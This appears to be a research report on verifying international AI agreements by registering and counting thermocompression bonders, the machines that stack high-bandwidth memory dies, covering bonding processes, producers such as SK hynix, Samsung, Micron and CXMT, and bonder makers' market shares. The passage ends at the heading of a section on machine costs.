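# Counting Thermocompression Bonders to Limit High-Bandwidth Memory Production

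## Why the machines that stack memory might be counted

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory that sits beside the processor in nearly all leading AI chips. It is a stack of thin DRAM dies on a base die that connects them to the processor. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and a die is a single unpackaged chip cut from a processed silicon wafer. Makers describe a stack by its height, not counting the base die, so a 12-high stack has twelve DRAM dies.

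Nearly all HBM stacks pass through a thermocompression (TC) bonder, a machine that places each die precisely and joins it to the one below with heat and pressure. Only a few firms build TC bonders, so a treaty to limit AI hardware could have inspectors register and count them. Inspectors could then use the count to work out the most HBM a state could make.

### What HBM is for and who makes it

An AI processor can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. Moving data between processor and memory increasingly limits the most advanced AI processors, according to An and Zhao (2026) in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, written for the equipment maker Applied Materials. HBM eases that limit with a very wide, very short connection. One stack has 1,024 data lines, or 2,048 in the newest generation, HBM4, compared with 32 for a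 chip of older graphics memory. The lines run through a silicon interposer, a thin slab of fine wiring under both the memory and the processor. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has five working stacks that together hold 80 gigabytes and deliver about three terabytes a second.

Of the alternatives to HBM, SRAM (the memory built into processors) is extremely fast but takes up too much room per bit, while DDR, the standard form of DRAM, is dense and cheap but delivers data too slowly, according to the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis. The research group Epoch AI lists HBM as one of three critical inputs to frontier AI chips, along with advanced logic dies and advanced packaging. It also finds that four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, so a limit on HBM would mostly affect AI.

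SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50%, 33% and 18%, respectively (the figures are rounded), and its table lists no other maker. Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest supplier in 2027, according to *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

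A fourth producer, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is now emerging in China. It is the country's largest DRAM maker, with about a tenth of world DRAM revenue. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that the company was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation that still brings in most HBM revenue. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), citing two unnamed people, described a slightly earlier stage, on 28 October, when CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* used the trade's term for trial runs that start before a process is fully proved, and gave 2027 as a possible date for mass production. These accounts are broadly consistent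 if the small quantities were trial output, which would put CXMT somewhere between trials and limited production in early December 2026.

According to Reuters, only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips so far meet specification, against about 70% at SK hynix, and in tests the product performed more like the previous generation. The company is going ahead because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough memory. The United States tightened its export controls on HBM in December 2024, and Chinese buyers who turn to unofficial channels can pay several times the normal price. A firm that continues production while scrapping or reworking most of its output is not following ordinary commercial sense, so inspectors should not assume that a determined state would stop when production becomes unprofitable.

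### The production steps

The route from bare silicon to a finished stack runs roughly as follows.

1. A memory plant builds DRAM circuits on a silicon wafer, much as it does for ordinary memory.
2. Etching tools cut deep, narrow holes into the wafer and plating tools fill them with metal, which creates the through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that will connect each die to its neighbours.
3. Grinders thin the wafer from the back until its dies have about one twenty-fifth of the thickness of conventional DRAM, by An and Zhao's figure.
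4. Saws or lasers dice the wafer into separate dies.
5. TC bonders stack the dies on the base die, so that tiny solder bumps on each one meet the contacts of the next.
6. A moulding press encases the stack in resin.
7. Testers check the finished stack, and the maker rejects those that fail.

The bonder comes in at the fifth step. Some makers complete every joint on the bonder, while others use it to place the dies and then melt the solder in an oven. There are good reasons to count machines at this step rather than elsewhere on the line. The first step is common to all DRAM, so counting the tools that print memory circuits would limit a country's total memory output and reveal little about HBM. CXMT, for example, has a tenth of the world's DRAM revenue but has barely begun to make HBM. Grinding, dicing and moulding are not specific to HBM either, since they are routine in other kinds of chip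 packaging.

Stacking is also slow, because each bonder handles only one die or a few at a time. A million 12-high stacks require twelve million die placements, so large output takes many machines. An inspector could also count the etching and plating tools used to make through-silicon vias, which also distinguish HBM from ordinary DRAM, but those tools process a whole wafer of dies at once, so the same output requires fewer of them.

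### What inspectors would need to know

If several states agree to limit their AI chips, or to keep every large group of AI chips under inspection, inspectors can visit the factories each state declares and check their output. Undeclared factories are harder to deal with. To judge how many AI chips an undeclared factory could make, inspectors need to know how much HBM the state could make outside its declared plants, because each current AI chip needs a fixed number of HBM stacks.

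The size of data centre that could stay hidden gives a rough idea of the precision required. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how well satellites, power records and other methods could find one. They concluded that a facility with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s is mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They would not rule out an undiscovered facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner tried to hide it. At five stacks per chip, that range corresponds to 50,000 to 500,000 stacks of HBM, though these are only orders of magnitude because newer chips may get more computing out of each stack. A method that could rule out secret production of 50,000 stacks a year would help at the scale where searches for buildings start to fail, but one that could rule out only ten million or more would be of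 little use.

Counting bonders cannot catch much smaller violations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s hold 80 memory stacks, which a single bonder could easily produce, so enforcing a threshold that low would take other measures.

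A limit on production also doesn't cover memory that already exists. A state could use stacks stored in a warehouse, pulled out of old chips, or bought through the unofficial channels that Reuters describes, and inspectors would have to account for those separately.

### What published proposals already track

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements track the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Seven include a registry of where chips are and six track chip production, but only three provide for inspections of chip factories and only two for export controls on the equipment inside. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for focusing on chips because data centres are too easy to hide, whereas fewer than twenty facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and it is practical to track a chip from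 there to its final location. They would also track critical machinery further up the supply chain, such as the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits on logic chips and is made only by the Dutch company ASML. They think tracking such machinery would probably be enough to prevent covert chip production for years.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors could use a factory's floor area, or the number of its lithography machines, to estimate the maximum number of chips it could produce. They give the idea one sentence and no figures, and they note that concealing manufacturing capacity from the inspectors would be a way around it. Counting bonders would apply the same method to memory production.

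Other proposals mention equipment in terms broad enough to include bonders. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines an agreement under which states report the location and identifying number of each advanced AI chip and "of the machines that make them", but does not specify which machines. Scher and colleagues include HBM in their monitoring of chip production, and their definition of chip-making equipment includes "advanced-packaging equipment", which would cover TC bonders. They leave the full list to an annex that has not yet been written.

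Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to giving a reason to count bonders. They argue that controlling new chips is feasible today because the supply chain is so narrow, and they cite the three HBM makers as part of their evidence. They think factories for frontier chips are too large and complex to build covertly, so secret ones are not yet a realistic danger. The danger grows as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, since a smaller and simpler factory would then be enough. At that point, they write, tracking manufacturing equipment as well as chips "would strengthen fab controls" (a fab is a chip factory). They treat this as a measure for later. CXMT's progress is a reason to adopt it sooner for memory, because CXMT is becoming the fourth HBM maker and export controls already limit its access to foreign machines.

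None of these proposals names thermocompression bonders, and no other published proposal appears to cover them specifically, so it is an open technical question whether counting them would work.

### A ceiling, and the conditions for one

If inspectors know how many TC bonders a state has, and of which types, can they work out the maximum number of HBM stacks it could make in a year?

Such a number is a ceiling on what a state could produce, rather than an estimate of what it does produce. A ceiling is sound as long as actual production never exceeds it, even if it is far too high. Whoever calculates one must therefore assume the best physically plausible conditions for the producer, with machines running day and night and every stack passing its tests.

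The yields that Reuters reports show how far usable output can fall below the number of stacks the bonders could complete. Bonders that could complete 100,000 stacks in a year would produce about 70,000 usable ones at SK hynix's yield and 20,000 to 30,000 at CXMT's. This is a simplification, since some of the losses may happen on the wafer, before any die reaches a bonder. An analyst estimating CXMT's output would use the low figure, but an inspector who wanted a ceiling would have to use 100,000, because yields improve with practice and CXMT has already sent its customers a second version of the chip with changes meant to raise them.

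A low ceiling on production rules out large secret output, whatever the state's intentions, but a high ceiling is not evidence of cheating, because the state may be using its machines badly, for something else, or not at all.

Inspectors can narrow their estimate of what undeclared plants could produce. For example, if a state is known to hold 400 bonders and 380 are under observation in declared plants, secret production cannot exceed what the other 20 could produce plus whatever the observed machines might produce without the inspectors' knowledge.

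All of this depends on three conditions:

- (a) Every stack needs a TC bonder.
- (b) The output of each bonder has a known maximum.
- (c) Inspectors know about every bonder.

Condition (a) holds today but may not last. An and Zhao write that today's advanced packages rely on thermocompression bonding, and they expect the industry to move to hybrid bonding, which joins dies copper to copper, without solder bumps, on a different kind of machine. Their employer sells a hybrid bonding system and so has an interest in that forecast. If the forecast is right, a register of TC bonders alone would miss the machines that make the newest memory. Condition (b) requires a figure for the most dies a machine could place in an hour under the best conditions. That figure varies with the model, the bonding process and the number of bond heads, the parts that hold and press the dies. Condition (c) would hold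 only if inspectors could account for machines sold before the register began, machines that have since changed hands, and machines that a state builds for itself.

Misjudging a bonder's speed does limited damage. If a bonder is twice as fast as the inspectors assumed, the true production ceiling is twice as high, and they can correct their estimate once they learn the real speed. Overlooking hidden bonders, or a way to stack memory without bonders, is more serious because the error could be any size, regardless of how many machines the inspectors counted. They might measure 400 machines perfectly while the state has another 400 in a building they don't know about.

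## How a bonder builds a memory stack

The number of stacks a bonder can make in a year depends on how long it spends on each die. The machine's speed and the stacking process together determine that time.

### One bonding cycle

A TC bonder builds stacks on an uncut wafer of base dies, adding memory dies one at a time. When the bonder makes the whole joint itself, each die goes through the cycle below. The details come from *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, the Dutch equipment maker Besi's specification for a two-headed bonder.

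1. **Pick-up.** The thinned dies arrive on a taped frame. An ejector pushes one die up from below, and an arm lifts it off, turns it over so that its solder bumps face down, and presents it to the bond head.
2. **Alignment.** One camera looks up at the bumps and another looks down at the place where the die will go. Motors shift and rotate the head until the two images match.
3. **Touchdown.** The head lowers the die until its bumps meet the pads below. The machine can control this movement by force, by height, or by both.
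4. **Heating.** A heater in the head takes the die past the melting point of the solder, about 220 °C for the usual tin-silver alloy, while the head goes on pressing.
5. **Cooling.** The head cools with the die still in its grip, so that the solder sets while the die is flat.
6. **Release.** The head lets go and returns for the next die.

ASMPT, based in Singapore, sells a comparable series, FIREBIRD. *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, a March 2026 white paper by ASMPT's chief scientific officer, Eitan, lists a bond force of 0.1 to 300 newtons and a maximum temperature of 400 °C. The maximum force is roughly the weight of 30 kilograms, applied to a die about a centimetre across. The head stays parallel to the surface below to within 3 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) over a width of 33 millimetres, and it places dies to within 2 µm. Besi quotes the same placement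 accuracy at three standard deviations, so about 997 placements in 1,000 should be within 2 µm. Besi's machine presses with 3 to 250 newtons and heats to 420 °C.

Changing the temperature takes much of the cycle. Besi's bond head heats at 200 °C a second and cools at 100 °C a second, so going from 100 °C to 300 °C and back takes at least three seconds, two of them for cooling. A bonder from Kulicke and Soffa (K&S), another large maker, would need about two seconds, based on the heating and cooling rates of 350 °C and 140 °C a second listed in semiconductor.directory's *APAMA PLUS-W*. ASMPT's *FIREBIRD TCB* puts the handling part of the cycle at under two seconds. A process that requires less heating and cooling of the bond head therefore lets the bonder attach more dies in the same time.

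### Why an ordinary placer is not enough

Most chips that sit face down on solder bumps are attached without a TC bonder. In *Advanced Packaging Part 3*, Patel (2022) describes the standard flip-chip process, in which a fast machine places the dies and an oven then melts the solder on dozens or even thousands of packages at once. The placement machine is several times faster than a TC bonder and costs much less. It also doesn't need to be very accurate. With large solder bumps, alignment "can be quite poor and still result in high yield", according to the review *Advances in waveguide to waveguide couplers for 3D integrated photonic packaging*.

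Memory dies for HBM are harder to join because they are so thin. Garrou's *IFTLE 370 3D-ASIP Part 3* summarises a conference talk from around 2018 in which Tom Strothmann of K&S explained the problem. The metal and insulating layers on the front of a die pull on the silicon differently from those on the back. A thick die resists the pull, but one ground down to 50 µm bends, and a 9 mm by 9 mm die can bow by as much as 40 µm. The gap between dies was only 15 µm in an 8-high stack that SK hynix described in 2023, so if a die with the worst bow were left to lie freely, many of its bumps would not touch their pads.

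The bumps also leave little room for sideways error. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes HBM-like stacks built with bumps 20 µm wide and 40 µm apart, a typical spacing for recent HBM. At that spacing, a die that lands 20 µm to the side has its bumps halfway between pads.

The bonder deals with both problems by holding the die flat, placing it accurately and pressing until the solder has set. Patel adds that the heat comes from above, so the die and its joints get hot while the material underneath stays cooler and warps less. Pressure also helps break up oxide on the metal, which would otherwise spoil the electrical contact.

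Pressing each die in turn can melt the joints underneath again, though, because heat from the newest die travels down through the silicon and copper. The bond head holds only the top die, so the one below can spring back to its warped shape while its solder is soft. According to Strothmann, this left uneven gaps between dies in stacks made with TC-CUF (thermocompression with capillary underfill), an older process in which the maker adds a liquid filler after bonding. HBM makers have since moved to two other ways of filling the gaps, which use the bonder very differently from each other.

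### Bonding through a film

In TC-NCF, thermocompression with non-conductive film, each die reaches the bonder with its filler already attached. A laminating machine presses a film of insulating resin over the bumps while the wafer is whole, and a saw then cuts the wafer into dies. When the bonder heats and presses a die, the film softens and flows around the bumps as the solder melts, then hardens and holds the gap fixed. Later heat from above can no longer shift the dies below, which prevents the fault that Strothmann described.

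The film has to flow properly in a very short time. If it doesn't, it leaves voids or traps filler particles around the bumps, according to *Thermal Management and Reliability Engineering of Advanced HBM Packages*, a review of HBM materials. More force helps the film flow but can crack the die. The force needed rises with die size and the number of bumps. In *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack* (2023), Lee, Park and colleagues at SK hynix say this is why a film process can't use as many bumps as they wanted.

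The bonder does nearly all the work of building a stack, which is what matters for counting. A 12-high stack takes twelve complete cycles of pressing, heating and cooling. The process uses no oven, and all the joints are finished once the bonder releases the last die.

### Placing first and melting later

SK hynix used film until its second generation of HBM, then switched in 2019 to mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF). Lee and colleagues describe the process for an 8-high stack. A machine dips each die in flux, a sticky liquid that removes oxide from the solder, and sets it in place without pressing. Once every stack on the wafer has all eight layers, an oven melts all the solder at once. A moulding press then forces liquid resin into the gaps and around the stacks.

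Warping was the main risk because nothing held the dies flat in the oven. The joints formed reliably as long as no die was bent by more than 20 µm in either direction. The team widened this limit to 30 µm by changing the order of placement. Neighbouring dies on a wafer tend to bend the same way, so stacking dies from scattered positions tends to cancel out bends that would otherwise add up. Doing without pressure also let SK hynix fit more bumps to carry heat away, and the memory ran 14 °C cooler than the film version under the same load.

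This original form of MR-MUF is close to the ordinary flip-chip process. It needs accurate placement, but the bonder's heat and force contribute little. SK hynix has not fully avoided thermocompression bonding, though *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) says it has managed to "sidestep" it. The same article describes how SK hynix's production came under threat in April 2025 when the Korean bonder maker Hanmi withdrew its service engineers, which shows that the company still depended heavily on people who maintain TC bonders.

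The explanation is probably a change that SK hynix made in 2023 for its 12-high HBM3, whose dies had to be 40% thinner than those of the 8-high version. At that thickness they warped too much for the original process. SK hynix says its newer process, Advanced MR-MUF, gives each die a "momentary burst of high heat" as it goes onto the stack. The burst fuses the bumps to a thin pad on the die below, which holds the new die flat until the oven melts all the joints together. A heated bond head is the obvious tool for this, so the bonder still heats each die, but only long enough to fix it in place.

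That saves time compared with a full bond, though SK hynix has not published how much. The head may have to cool after each burst of heat before it can dip the next die in flux, which would reduce the saving. Flux starts to react if it gets too warm, and Strothmann put the limit for dipping at 100 °C.

Most sources, including SK hynix and Patel and colleagues, describe MR-MUF as the more productive process overall. Eitan, whose employer sells bonders for either method, lists lower throughput among the drawbacks of film. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) instead describes film as more productive and better at conducting heat. It consists of live notes from a talk, with an apology for typing errors, and its claim about heat contradicts measurements by SK hynix's own engineers. The author may have swapped two columns of a slide.

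### Tacking, then pressing many dies at once

A film process can also split the work between two machines. The bonder tacks each die, attaching it just firmly enough to stay put, and a separate press later applies the full heat and force to many dies at once. *High throughput thermal compression NCF bonding* (Nonaka, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2014) describes a version developed at the Japanese materials company Toray. Because the press made the main bond, the bonder's head could stay at one temperature, which removed the slow cooling step from every cycle.

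Strothmann estimated that tacking could raise a bonder's throughput from 1,700 to 3,500 dies an hour when building 4-high film stacks, if a separate press finished the joints. These figures are old and apply to short stacks, but they show that a bonder might handle twice as many dies without any change to its hardware.

The table compares how the work divides in each case.

| Process | What the bonder does to each die | What other machines do | Known use |
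|---|---|---|---|
| TC-NCF, die by die | Places it, presses, melts the solder, cools | Laminator applies the film beforehand | Samsung and Micron, HBM4 |
| TC-NCF with tacking | Places it and attaches it lightly | Laminator applies the film; press completes many joints together | Toray's development work; K&S's estimates |
| Original MR-MUF | Dips it in flux and places it | Oven melts all joints; moulding press fills the gaps | SK hynix, up to 8-high HBM3 |
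| Advanced MR-MUF | Dips it in flux, places it, heats it briefly | Oven melts all joints; moulding press fills the gaps | SK hynix, 12-high HBM3 and later |

### What the three producers use for HBM4

The split between film and moulding has carried over into HBM4. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Fuels HBM4 Race* (2026) reported in January 2026 that SK hynix was using MR-MUF while Samsung and Micron still used TC-NCF. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reported that an SK hynix engineer told the conference in August that the company was extending MR-MUF through HBM4, with the 12-high version in mass production and the 16-high version in tests with customers. Samsung had considered hybrid bonding, which needs different machines, but TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026) reported in July that Samsung and SK hynix had both kept conventional thermocompression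 for this generation.

Patel and colleagues write that the film process at Samsung and Micron uses a complete thermocompression step for every layer, as in the first row of the table. That describes their usual practice, but some production lines may use tacking.

The equipment makers have also stayed close to the established design. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Begins Production of 'TC Bonder 4' for HBM4* describes the TC Bonder 4, Hanmi's machine for HBM4, as an improved version of the company's existing bonder. For now, the machines a register would have to cover are recognisably the same kind that made earlier generations of HBM.

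### Bonding without flux

Flux leaves a residue that the factory has to wash out before filling the gaps in the stack, and washing is getting harder as the gaps narrow. Fluxless bonding removes the oxide another way.

Eitan compares two methods of removing the oxide. The first uses formic acid vapour, which reacts with the oxide and can leave salt crystals. These need washing off, because any that remain can cause voids in the resin. The second method, ASMPT's, uses a plasma containing reactive hydrogen, which turns the oxide's oxygen into water vapour and leaves nothing to clean. This is the company's own product, so the comparison is hardly neutral, but ASMPT has made a 16-high sample with a large HBM supplier that Eitan doesn't name.

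The bonder applies the plasma treatment to both the die and the surface that will receive it, then makes the full joint. A moulding step fills the gaps afterwards. The process combines the one-by-one bonding of TC-NCF with the resin of MR-MUF. A factory that switched to it from Advanced MR-MUF would move work from the oven back to the bonder, and would need more bonders for the same output unless the new heads were much faster.

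SK hynix began a full evaluation of fluxless bonding in late 2025, intending to use it for all its 16-high HBM4, but decided to wait after finding the results disappointing and the technology premature, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix May Stick With MR-MUF for HBM4 16-High* (2026), which relays a Korean report. The company expects to need a new bonding technique only above 20 layers. Hanmi plans to offer fluxless bonding as an option on its Wide TC Bonder, a machine for larger dies. In November 2025, Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor to Launch Wide TC Bonder* gave the launch date as the second half of 2026, but by October 2026 it had slipped to 2027, according to Chiang's *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (2026).

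### What sixteen dies demand

A finished HBM4 stack must be no taller than 775 µm, the thickness of the processor's wafer. A taller stack would stick up beside the processor and get in the way of the cooling plate. Fitting sixteen dies instead of twelve therefore requires thinner dies and smaller gaps between them.

Published figures for die thickness disagree. Tom's Hardware gives about 50 µm for the dies in SK hynix's 16-high stack, but that can't be right for all sixteen, which would measure 800 µm even without the base die or the gaps, more than the stack's total height of 775 µm. TrendForce's figure of 30 µm is more plausible because sixteen such dies take up 480 µm and leave 295 µm for everything else. According to Tom's Hardware, the gaps are half the size of those in the 12-high version. SK hynix regards filling them while keeping the dies flat as its main manufacturing problem at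 this height.

Bonders have to place dies more accurately as the bumps move closer together. An error of 2 µm is a twentieth of the distance between bumps that are 40 µm apart. According to ServeTheHome's notes, the practical limit of MR-MUF is a spacing of about 18 µm, where the same error is a ninth of the distance. Eitan expects the next bonders to place dies to within 0.8 µm, which would bring the error back to roughly a twentieth.

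A 16-high stack also needs a third more placements than a 12-high one, so it takes longer to build even if each placement takes the same time. Each extra placement is another chance to spoil the stack. Patel and colleagues use a simple rule in which every layer has the same chance of bonding correctly. If that chance is 99%, about 89% of 12-high stacks survive and about 85% of 16-high ones. The real difference is probably larger, since small tilts that do no harm at one layer can add up over sixteen.

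Some existing machines may not be able to do this work. Besi's standard specification covers dies down to 50 µm, with thinner ones "on request". Patel and colleagues report that a batch of ASMPT bonders bought by SK hynix did not work for 12-high HBM3E. But an inspector could not safely leave such machines out of a ceiling, because new tooling or a better recipe might make them usable, and they could still build shorter stacks.

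### Why a register has to record the process

Suppose two factories each own 100 identical bonders. One uses them to make complete joints through film, while the other only tacks its dies in place and finishes the joints in a separate press. If Strothmann's estimate held for modern stacks, the second factory could place about twice as many dies. A register that listed only makes, models and serial numbers would show no difference between the two factories.

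A bonder's model gives some indication of its use, but not a reliable one. DKSH's *HANMI*, a distributor's catalogue, lists some Hanmi models for film bonding and others, with four heads, for low-force bonding. But according to TrendForce's *Rising HBM Production by Samsung and SK Hynix* (2024), Hanmi's bonders are compatible with both TC-NCF and MR-MUF, while those of Samsung's subsidiary SEMES are specialised for film. Purchases are hard to interpret too. When SK hynix ordered seven bonders from ASMPT in November 2025, industry observers guessed that they were for research into fluxless bonding, but a person familiar with the company told the Korean press that they were ordinary tools from an existing supply deal.

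Inspectors inside a declared factory can check directly which process it uses. Reflow ovens next to the bonders suggest MR-MUF, and film laminators suggest TC-NCF. Cutting open a finished stack would show whether film or moulding resin fills the gaps between dies. It might not show whether the factory tacked the dies first, but the bonder's records of temperature and force probably would. Inspectors would have to repeat these checks, because a factory can change its process without buying new bonders.

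Such a change is not easy. SK hynix spent years developing MR-MUF, and the resin it uses for the process comes from the Japanese supplier Namics under an exclusive agreement. TrendForce reports that the agreement is close to expiring, which may make the resin easier for others to obtain. Inspectors would need to find out which process an emerging producer such as CXMT has chosen and which others it could adopt. They could not observe the process used on bonders outside declared factories, so a sound ceiling on those machines' output would have to assume the fastest process they could run.

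## Who makes the machines, what they cost and how many exist

About ten companies outside China build nearly all the bonders that stack HBM, and the largest is Korean. None of them appears to publish how many HBM bonders it has sold, so outsiders have to estimate the number from sales revenue and prices. The revenue figures come mostly from the companies themselves and market analysts. The prices are less reliable because they come largely from unnamed industry sources quoted in the Korean press.

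### Who sells the most

The most detailed public ranking of makers covers the first nine months of 2025. The research firm TechInsights compiled it and Hanmi released the results, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025). It covers only bonders for HBM and ranks makers by revenue rather than the number of machines sold. Hanmi sold $247.7 million worth, 71.2% of the market, so the whole market was about $348 million (247.7 ÷ 0.712). The table multiplies that total by each maker's share.

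| Maker | Home | Known HBM customers | Share of revenue | Implied sales, January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanmi Semiconductor | South Korea | SK hynix, Micron | 71.2% | $248 million |
| SEMES | South Korea | Samsung | 13.1% | $46 million |
| ASMPT | Singapore | SK hynix, and others it has not named | 5.6% | $19 million |
| Yamaha Robotics | Japan | Apparently not public | 5.6% | $19 million |
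| All others | Various | SK hynix (from Hanwha Semitech) | 4.5% | $16 million |

Hanmi had a reason to publicise this ranking, but its accounts are consistent with it. Subtracting fourth-quarter sales from the annual figure in Digital Today (2026) gives total sales of 493.7 billion won for the same nine months. TechInsights' figure for Hanmi's HBM bonders converts to about 366 billion won, or 74% of that total, which leaves a believable amount for the company's other products.

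No newer ranking appears to be public. Hanmi was still quoting 71.2% in March 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026).

Other published figures seem to conflict with these because they are shares of different markets. In April 2025 the Chosun Daily put Hanmi's share at 90%, but only of bonders for HBM3E, according to TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025). Samsung was redesigning its HBM3E at the time because of poor yields, so this figure may have left out many of the bonders SEMES had sold to Samsung.

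ASMPT's figure is a target for a much wider market than HBM bonders alone. In December 2025 the company said it was in a position to win 35% to 40% of an "expanded" market for TC bonders, which it expected to exceed $1 billion by 2027 (ASMPT, 2025). That market includes bonders that attach processors to wafers and circuit boards. At $1 billion a year, ASMPT's share would be worth $350 million to $400 million, about twenty times what it earned from HBM bonders in nine months of 2025.

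Analysts who count every kind of TC bonder also get a larger total than TechInsights. Yole Group's *Advanced packaging is the engine driving back‑end equipment growth* estimates sales of $542 million in 2025. Hanmi's HBM bonders probably brought in about $290 million that year, assuming they stayed at 74% of its sales in the fourth quarter. Hanmi's share from these machines is therefore about 71% of the market by TechInsights' estimate and a little over half by Yole's.

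### The Korean makers

Hanmi, based in Incheon, began developing HBM bonders with SK hynix in 2015. Its total sales rose from 159.0 billion won in 2023 to 558.9 billion in 2024 and 576.7 billion (about $390 million) in 2025. These figures come from *곽동신 한미반도체 회장, HBM 장비 혁신 주도⋯3년 연속 매출 신기록 가시권* (권, 2026), a profile of Hanmi's chairman. In the third quarter of 2026, the company sold 181.0 billion won of equipment, and half of that was operating profit.

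Hanmi's sales swing sharply from quarter to quarter. They halved to 83.0 billion won at the end of 2025 and fell again to 50.9 billion in early 2026. According to Yole Group's *Semiconductor Back End Equipment Market Monitor* (2026), sales fell because memory makers had bought most of the bonders they needed for HBM3E and were still placing their orders for HBM4. Hanmi expects a record fourth quarter and a record year.

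Samsung's subsidiary SEMES sold 100 billion won of bonders in 2023 and aimed for more than 250 billion in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Semes, Mass Production of Next-Generation TC Bonder for HBM*. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rises on Expectations of Increased Demand for HBM TC Bonder* cites an analyst at DS Investment & Securities who put Hanmi's bonder sales at about 10 billion won for 2023 and forecast over 300 billion for 2024. A count based on Hanmi's current lead would therefore miss many of the older machines, which SEMES probably built for Samsung.

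TechInsights' 2025 market share for SEMES implies sales of about 67 billion won in nine months, well below the pace of SEMES's 2024 target. Samsung may have bought fewer machines, SEMES may have missed the target, or a subsidiary's sales to its parent may be hard for analysts to see. SEMES is still developing its bonders. At a trade fair in October 2026, it showed the TRONIX-T, which places dies to within 1 µm, according to *HBM 쌓고 보이지 않는 먼지까지 잡는다…K반도체 장비 총출동* (권, 2026).

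Samsung might also become a Hanmi customer. Relations between the two soured after a patent dispute with SEMES in 2011, but *The TC Bonder Drama* (Wang, 2025) cites Korean press reports from April 2025 that Samsung was considering working with Hanmi to fix its HBM3E.

Hanwha Semitech is the newest of the three. SK hynix signed a supply deal with it in March 2025 to have a second source. The newspaper Pulse described Hanmi as SK hynix's exclusive supplier since 2017, though SK hynix has also bought ASMPT machines. Hanmi responded to the deal by accusing Hanwha of infringing its patents, and the dispute was ongoing in December 2025.

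Hanwha's bonder sales don't appear to be public, but TechInsights' ranking leaves at most $16 million for Hanwha and the other smaller makers combined. *Hanwha Semitech expands packaging tools as TCB turns profitable* (Fan, 2026) reports that TC bonders brought Hanwha Semitech back into profit in the second quarter of 2026, so its share has probably grown since the ranking.

### Makers outside Korea

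ASMPT has long sold TC bonders for logic chips and moved into HBM more recently. Its *Announcement Of Unaudited 2025 Third Quarter Results* (2025) describes the company's machine for 12-high HBM4 as the first to win orders from several HBM makers. ASMPT's overall business has grown sharply since then, with revenue of $669 million and a record $1.13 billion of new orders in the third quarter of 2026.

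Little of that growth came from memory. ASMPT's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月之二零二六年第三季度未经审核业绩公布* (2026) attributes the record mainly to logic bonders, board-assembly equipment and photonics. HBM makers had put off larger investments while they reconsidered how to balance memory density, heat and cost. ASMPT reported $339 million of advanced-packaging revenue for the first half of 2026, but this includes photonics and board-assembly equipment, so it doesn't measure bonder revenue alone.

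Two Japanese companies also sell TC bonders. Yamaha Robotics, which owns the bonder maker Shinkawa, tied with ASMPT in TechInsights' ranking. Toray Engineering, whose sister materials business developed the film process described earlier, is on Yole Group's list of suppliers but was not in TechInsights' top four.

Besi and K&S matter more in other kinds of packaging. Besi had revenue of €591.3 million in 2025. By then, five customers in logic, memory and photonics had adopted its newest TC bonder, TC Next, according to Besi's *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q4-25 and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026). The company does not say how many of the five make memory. Its orders for all products reached €342.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 96% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Besi's Third-Quarter Order Value Nearly Doubles as Revenue Outlook Holds* (2026).

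Besi is better known for its hybrid bonders, and customers had ordered more than 150 of them by the end of 2025. *어플라이드, 베시 지분 20%로…AI칩 '하이브리드 본딩' 경쟁 가열* (권, 2026) reports that Applied Materials, which develops hybrid bonding systems with Besi, agreed in October 2026 to raise its stake in the company from 9% to about 20%, subject to an American antitrust review. Singapore-based K&S also sells TC bonders, but Yole Group attributes its recent growth to ball bonders, which attach fine wires to chips. Any sales of HBM bonders by Besi and K&S in early 2025 would have to be part of the same $16 million that includes Hanwha's.

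### What a machine costs

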